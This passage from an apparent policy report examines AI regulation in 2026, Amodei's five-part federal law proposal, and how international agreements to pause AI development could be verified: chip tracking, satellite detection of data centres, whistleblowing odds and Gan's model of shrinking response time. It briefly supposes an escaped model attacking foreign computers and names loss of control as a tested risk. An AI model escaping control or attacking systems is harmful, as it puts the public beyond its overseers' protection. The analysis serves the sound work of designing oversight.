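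The European Union (EU) has gone furthest. The European Commission can demand information about a general-purpose model, test it, fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. The strictest duties apply to models that pose systemic risk, which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. But the duties largely depend on a model reaching the EU market. An American company that trains a model in Texas and uses it only for its own research may be outside the Commission's authority. Several of the worst incidents of 2026 began with internal use.

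Laws like these are good evidence of what a government may do and what its legislators wanted, but poor evidence of what developers do. If a state receives few incident reports, companies may have had few incidents or may have kept quiet about them. Similarly, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly continued to develop biological weapons.

The United States and China have not yet made any commitment to each other on AI that either could break. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Axios and Reuters reported that the next exchange was due by November. Amodei welcomed the incident channel. It does not limit what either country may build, but it could be useful if, for example, an escaped model attacked Chinese computers and Beijing had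 to decide quickly whether the attack was deliberate.

### The law that Amodei wants

Amodei's essay of 30 November argues that voluntary measures cannot be enough, because one company's defection could put the public at risk. He therefore outlined a federal law with five parts. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them in detail:

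1. A developer would assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
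3. Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. Developers could not keep advancing capabilities unless safety measures kept up.

The power to block internal training would be the largest change, since no existing American law clearly provides it. Amodei wants a defined administrative process so that officials cannot make arbitrary or secret decisions. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that companies that followed the rules could still face lawsuits for harm, and that states could pass stricter laws. Both provisions weaken the suspicion that Anthropic wants federal law to protect itself.

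The effect of a law depends heavily on how it defines an unacceptable risk. Politico obtained an earlier draft, a confidential proposal that Anthropic had prepared in October. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, the draft would let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. That threshold is far below 100 million deaths, so it would cover every catastrophe discussed here that officials could foresee. But a threat can be hard to prove. The testers of GPT-6 Astra could not tell whether the model was safe, and such a model would be allowed under a law that requires officials to show a threat but blocked under one that requires developers to show safety.

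The speed limit could take the form of Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to keep automated AI research from "accelerating out of control", as quoted in Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*. A fixed wait slows a developer more when progress is faster. If a better model arrives every 180 days, a 90-day wait puts researchers half a generation behind the newest model on average. If one arrives every 90 days, they are a full generation behind, and if one arrives every 45 days, they are two generations behind.

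The wait would apply only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", and that phrase could undo much of the wait's effect. If the threshold were a 10% improvement over the previous model, a developer could release eight successive models, each 9% better than the last, and nearly double capability without ever having to wait. Legislators could prevent this by having each new model compared with the last one that completed a wait, but somebody would still need to measure capability in a way that developers could not manipulate.

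According to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), Amodei wants Congress to pass three export-control bills alongside these rules: the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act.

### Its chances in the new Congress

In January 2027, Democrats take control of the House of Representatives and the Senate. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has said AI will be a top priority. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan told Newsweek that voters had shown in the midterm elections that they were unhappy about AI, and that some Republicans might now cooperate. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expected Trump to veto whatever passed. Many Republicans would have to defy the president to override a veto, because an override takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290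 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

Supporters of regulation do not agree on a bill. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception of Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic as chilly. Some critics think they are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI outright. OpenAI prefers a federal framework by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It also supports a Senate proposal on catastrophic risks that leaders of both parties were drafting in September. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January will have to start again.

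A narrow measure is more likely to become law than Amodei's whole outline. Trump might accept incident reporting or chip controls, especially if Congress attached them to a defence or spending bill that he wanted to sign. A law letting the government stop training runs would contradict his stated policy. Unless he changes his mind or loses the support of much of his party, such a law will probably have to wait for the next president, who takes office in January 2029.

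## Whether a secret violation could be detected in time

If two rival governments agreed to restrain AI development, each would want to check that the other was complying. A US law allowing the government to stop a training run, for example, would not show China that the government was using that power. The checks would also have to be quick, because a secret AI project might need only months to gain a decisive lead. The Soviet Union hid the extent of its biological weapons programme for more than fifteen years.

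### What a covert project can and cannot hide

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, a building to house them, a lot of electricity and a skilled team. The chips are easiest to track when they are new. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a handful of plants could count new chips and track each one to a data centre.

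Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Those million chips, about 5% of the total, would fill ten data centres of 100,000 chips each. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch has located buildings that hold about 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large buildings.

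Large data centres are visible from space, mainly because of their cooling equipment. They are usually compared in units of Nvidia's H100 chip, and a facility with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW). In a test, one researcher's program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every facility above 10 MW and missed all four below that size.

| H100s or equivalent | Power | What is visible outside | Data centres worldwide with at least that much power |
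|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | A large cooling plant, unusual on a small building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The 10 MW limit is based on that one test, and intelligence agencies can probably do better than researchers who use public images. But the test was easier than the real task, because nobody had tried to hide the buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could completely rule out a deliberately hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though one at the upper end would be hard to hide.

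Electricity records help in much the same way and also work best for large sites, but they are becoming less useful as chips become more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) cites an estimate that the work chips do per watt increases by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, work that needs 10 MW today would need about 4 MW in two years.

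A facility too small for satellites to recognise could still train a strong model. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts the training of DeepSeek-V3 at about 2.8 million chip-hours. Some people doubt that figure, but if it is right, 1,000 similar chips could repeat the run in about four months. Leading models need far more chips. Developers were already training them on roughly 10,000 to 100,000 H100s in 2025. Satellites are therefore much more likely to find a covert project that tries to overtake the leading models than one that tries to stay a year or two behind them.

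### Small experiments and large gains

Research is much easier to hide than a large training run. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations and estimates from the original papers how much computing power their inventors used. As mentioned earlier, about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed no more than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that limits on computing power alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

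The estimate leaves out failed experiments, which papers rarely report, and much of the later work needed to confirm that an idea succeeds in a large model. It also covers only open-weight models. But researchers with few chips would use them more carefully. The amount of hardware used to develop each innovation has roughly doubled every year, and if that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. A limit on chips would then slow research more, but a laboratory with that many chips would still be hard to recognise from above.

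Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the most important gains depend on scale. According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed innovations from small models to see how much each had contributed, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They attribute most of the rest to two changes whose benefit grows with the amount of compute: replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, and using a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. The two changes make up 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. That figure involves a long extrapolation, because their largest model had 29 million weights and frontier models have many billions.

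The history of the transformer shows that Barnett's finding is compatible with that of Gundlach and colleagues. The transformer's inventors trained every model in their paper on one machine with eight chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as a single H100. But in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the required performance rose. A secret laboratory could discover an idea like this with very little equipment, but it would need a large data centre to get most of the benefit.

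### The draft agreement from MIRI

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI restricts both chips and research. The United States and China would lead it and press other countries to join. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations in total, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The upper limit is strict, since DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about four times as many operations. People could keep using existing models.

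Governments would locate existing chips, track new ones, and require any group of more than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Training times help explain the low limit. If the chips run at 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and five years to reach the upper limit of 10^24. A hidden group of 10,000 could reach that upper limit in about three days.

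Chip controls would fail without limits on research because better algorithms reduce the number of chips a violation needs. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite (computing needs fall threefold each year, close to the halving every eight months mentioned earlier), a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years and 370 in three. A project that satellites could find at first would soon be too small to recognise. A single discovery could also reduce the number of chips suddenly. The research behind that rate credits the transformer with a sevenfold reduction in computing needs, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Gundlach and colleagues give some reason to think that progress would be slower for projects with few chips, but they studied past innovations, and researchers working under a chip limit would look for methods that suit small clusters.

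Research restrictions would fail without chip controls because a developer can make a better model by using known methods with more chips. Chip controls also help inspectors enforce the research restrictions. Under the treaty, inspectors would check that monitored training runs use only approved methods, so a secret laboratory could not use its discovery on the largest clusters without revealing it.

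Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would give up benefits from better AI, end the American lead, and create tools that an authoritarian government could misuse. They think the halt might have to last decades. They say the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, and propose starting with milder steps that build confidence between governments.

### What inspectors would do

Scher lists 28 methods for checking compliance with the research restrictions and warns that some may prove undesirable. Many apply only to organisations that have declared themselves. The table gives the main methods for declared organisations and for secret projects.

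| Method | What it involves | Precedent | Main cost or weakness | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing | Secure, anonymous channels, with rewards and protection | The American securities regulator pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, over $2 billion since 2010 | Someone has to know about the project and take the risk | Easy to set up |
| Interviews | Questions to researchers and officials, perhaps with their own government present | Chemical weapons inspectors may interview a facility's staff | People can lie, and lie detectors are unreliable | Easy to set up |
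| Intelligence gathering | Watching for unusual hiring, chip rentals and communications | Arms treaties from SALT I to New START protect each side's own monitoring | AI research leaves few physical traces | Agencies already do it |
| Short-notice inspections | Searches of suspect sites, perhaps with an international judge's approval | The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states this right, with no right of refusal | Tip-offs, and intrusion on innocent people | No state has yet used the chemical weapons version |
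| Resident auditors | Outside inspectors who work full time in declared laboratories | American nuclear plants have had resident inspectors since 1978 | They see trade secrets, and only at known sites | Anthropic admits a few outside evaluators by choice |
| Review of code and training runs | Software that looks for forbidden research or new methods | Companies use similar tools to find bugs and security flaws | Inspectors must know that the software sees all the code and cannot be fooled | Needs more development |

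Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the best ways to find a secret project. Baker, Kulp and colleagues write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that whistleblowing could work even if a project spread its training over many small clusters, which would make physical searches much harder. Scher and Thiergart rated human sources, including whistleblowers and interviews, as highly feasible within a year.

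How well whistleblowing works depends on how likely each person is to speak up. Suppose a secret project has 200 staff, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 87% within a year, but about 40% within three months. With 20 staff, the chance within a year is 18%.

The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that 1% could be far too high. If 20,000 people worked in it for 15 years before Vladimir Pasechnik defected with firm evidence, that is one decisive report per 300,000 person-years. At that rate, a project of 200 people would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposure in a year. But Soviet scientists could not easily leave the country, and no foreign government had promised them a reward. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which would remove one of the main reasons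 to stay silent and presumably raise the rate, though nobody knows by how much.

Intelligence agencies would also read published research, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear science. This would help mainly against people who defy the rules openly, since a covert project would not publish. Resident auditors and code reviews make it harder for a known company to cheat on its own premises, but they do not help find a laboratory unknown to the authorities.

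Scher therefore regards secret data centres as the hardest problem. It will get harder as AI systems take over more of the research, because a covert project will need fewer people who might reveal it.

### How the time to respond shrinks

A violation that inspectors are certain to find may still succeed if they find it too late. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026) argues that this danger grows during a pause even when both sides obey. A pause stops capability research, but companies keep building data centres, for instance to serve customers. A government that breaks the agreement later can use the extra chips to make the same forbidden advance in less time.

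A calculation much simpler than Gan's shows the effect. Suppose a secret advance would take 12 months if started at the beginning of a pause, and the compute available for it grows 2.5 times a year. Started t years into the pause, it would take 12 ÷ 2.5^t months, which is 4.8 months after one year and 1.9 after two. If the other side needs three months to detect a violation and respond, it can do so in time only if the violation starts in the first 18 months or so.

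This calculation assumes that the advance requires a fixed amount of computing, that twice the compute makes it twice as fast, and that the violator always controls the same share of the chips. It ignores any chips added after the violation begins. It also assumes that algorithms do not improve and that detection never gets faster. A cap on chips changes the result a great deal:

| | Months needed at the start | After one year | After two years | When three months becomes too slow |
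|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 2.5 times a year | 12 | 4.8 | 1.9 | After 18 months |
| A cap limits growth to 1.25 times a year | 12 | 9.6 | 7.7 | After about six years |
| A cap stops growth at the start | 12 | 12 | 12 | Never |
| A cap stops growth after one year | 12 | 4.8 | 4.8 | Never |
| A cap stops growth at the start, but algorithms become three times as efficient each year | 12 | 4 | 1.3 | After 15 months |

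A late cap preserves only the time that is left. The last row shows the problem that MIRI's treaty tries to solve by restricting research. If algorithms keep improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, even a complete freeze on chips gains little time.

The assumption that doubling compute doubles the speed of research is probably too pessimistic, because researchers run out of useful experiments and some work can't go faster. If four times the compute only doubled the speed, the advance would still take 7.6 months after one year, and detecting a violation within three months would be soon enough for about three years.

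Gan's model includes diminishing returns of this kind, with a follower that starts six months behind a leader. If only the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it makes most of its early progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. When both stop, compute still doubles every six months, but research speed doubles only every year, and learning from the leader doesn't speed up at all. A follower that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to catch up if it began at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began after one year, and 5.7 if it began after two. An alarm ten months after the violation began would therefore be soon enough in the first case but too late in the other two.

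Gan then asks whether two governments would choose to enter and keep such an agreement. In his example, each government gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a violation that the other side does not answer in time, and 1 from an open race. If the chance of discovery in time is q, a violation is worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average, which is less than 2.5 once q is above about 32%. Deterrence can therefore work even if two violations in three would succeed. A government that trusts its rival to calculate in the same way may find that sufficient, but one that fears a single successful violation would be fatal will find it alarming.

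As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the same chance of discovery, which makes monitoring more expensive. In Gan's main example, after almost 19 months monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the two governments. The similarity to the 18 months in the simple calculation is a coincidence. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to about 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If a government needs two months to restart its own programme after an alarm, the limit falls to 11 months.

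An agreement is harder to sustain between more equal rivals. A follower six months behind the leader but with as much compute could catch up in 4.4 months through its own research. At Gan's main estimate of monitoring costs, no agreement between them would work, though one could start if monitoring cost half as much. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause by the United States and China, from 2035 to 2040, which is far longer than the limit in any of these examples. Gan finds that the limit rises if both countries also commit to the same safety research and let inspectors verify it, because each then gains more from restraint. In the main example, it rises to about 25 months.

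The exact dates deserve little confidence, because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration and took several other figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. In his model, inspectors never raise a false alarm, and catching up with the paused leader counts as a decisive success, even though a leader that waits out a three-year pause in his simulation still reaches the most advanced level first. The general point is more reliable, because it depends only on compute continuing to grow and being useful to a violator.

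A discovery also has to lead to a response. In Gan's model the response is to restart the race, which a government may not want to do if it thinks the race is very dangerous. When he uses the high risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, the threat to restart becomes believable only six months into the pause, after safety research has made a race less deadly. MIRI's treaty relies instead on sanctions and, if they fail, on disrupting the forbidden project. Under either approach, three months from the start of a violation to an effective response would be very fast. Google took about 19 months to notice that one of its own employees, Linwei Ding, was copying its files.

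### When secrecy gets in the way of verification

Many measures that protect model weights and algorithmic insights from thieves could also hide a violation. Isolated computing clusters and strict limits on who may read the code keep out inspectors as well as spies. Dividing the work so that few people understand all of it also means fewer employees know enough to report a secret project.

Inspection can also reveal too much. An auditor who reads a developer's training code may learn how to build a better model. If the auditor works for a rival government, the agreement could spread the knowledge it was meant to contain. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness that proves a state is complying can also make it less secure. Gan's model leaves out this risk, so agreements may be harder to sustain than in the model.

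The conflict between inspecting developers and protecting their methods is worse for some checks than for others. Counting chips or measuring a building's electricity use reveals little about a developer's methods, but also little about what the chips are doing. Inspectors could learn what the chips are doing by reading the code, but this would expose the methods. Anthropic has tried a compromise with its embedded evaluators, who cannot see the architecture of its models. An inspector with the same restriction could check when a training run began but might miss a forbidden new architecture.

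Several proposals aim to let inspectors check whether a developer is following the rules without seeing its secrets. Scher suggests that software could read all of a developer's code and report only whether it breaks the rules. Other researchers have proposed mathematical proofs that a developer trained a model as it declared, and chips that report what kind of work they are doing. These methods still require trust in the tools. The developer has to trust that the software isn't copying its code, and the inspectors have to trust that the software has been given all the code and that nobody has tampered with the chips.

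Other proposals don't require inspectors to see developers' secrets. The IAEA compares the plans of nuclear facilities with the actual buildings, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same with data centres to check for undeclared rooms full of chips. Some secrecy even helps, because fewer people outside the agreement will be able to start their own projects if developers protect their weights and methods from everyone except the inspectors.

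Some of the proposed methods have been tested much more than others. Governments have long used paid whistleblowers, interviews and resident inspectors in other fields, but this does not show how well those methods would find a small AI laboratory. Researchers have tested satellite recognition on known data centres. AI companies already run software that looks for forbidden uses of their own models. Scher thinks they could easily add AI research to the forbidden uses, but would find it very hard to prove to outsiders that the software covers every chip.

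The tools that would best allow verification without exposing secrets are the least ready. Scher judged in 2026 that significant research was still needed on how to check what chips are doing and how to prove which data a developer had used to train a model. MIRI's treaty would begin with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips, with the goal of later using tamper-resistant monitoring built into them. If the United States and China agreed to a pause before such tools were ready, each would have to either let the other's inspectors close to its most valuable technology or accept weaker evidence that the other was complying.
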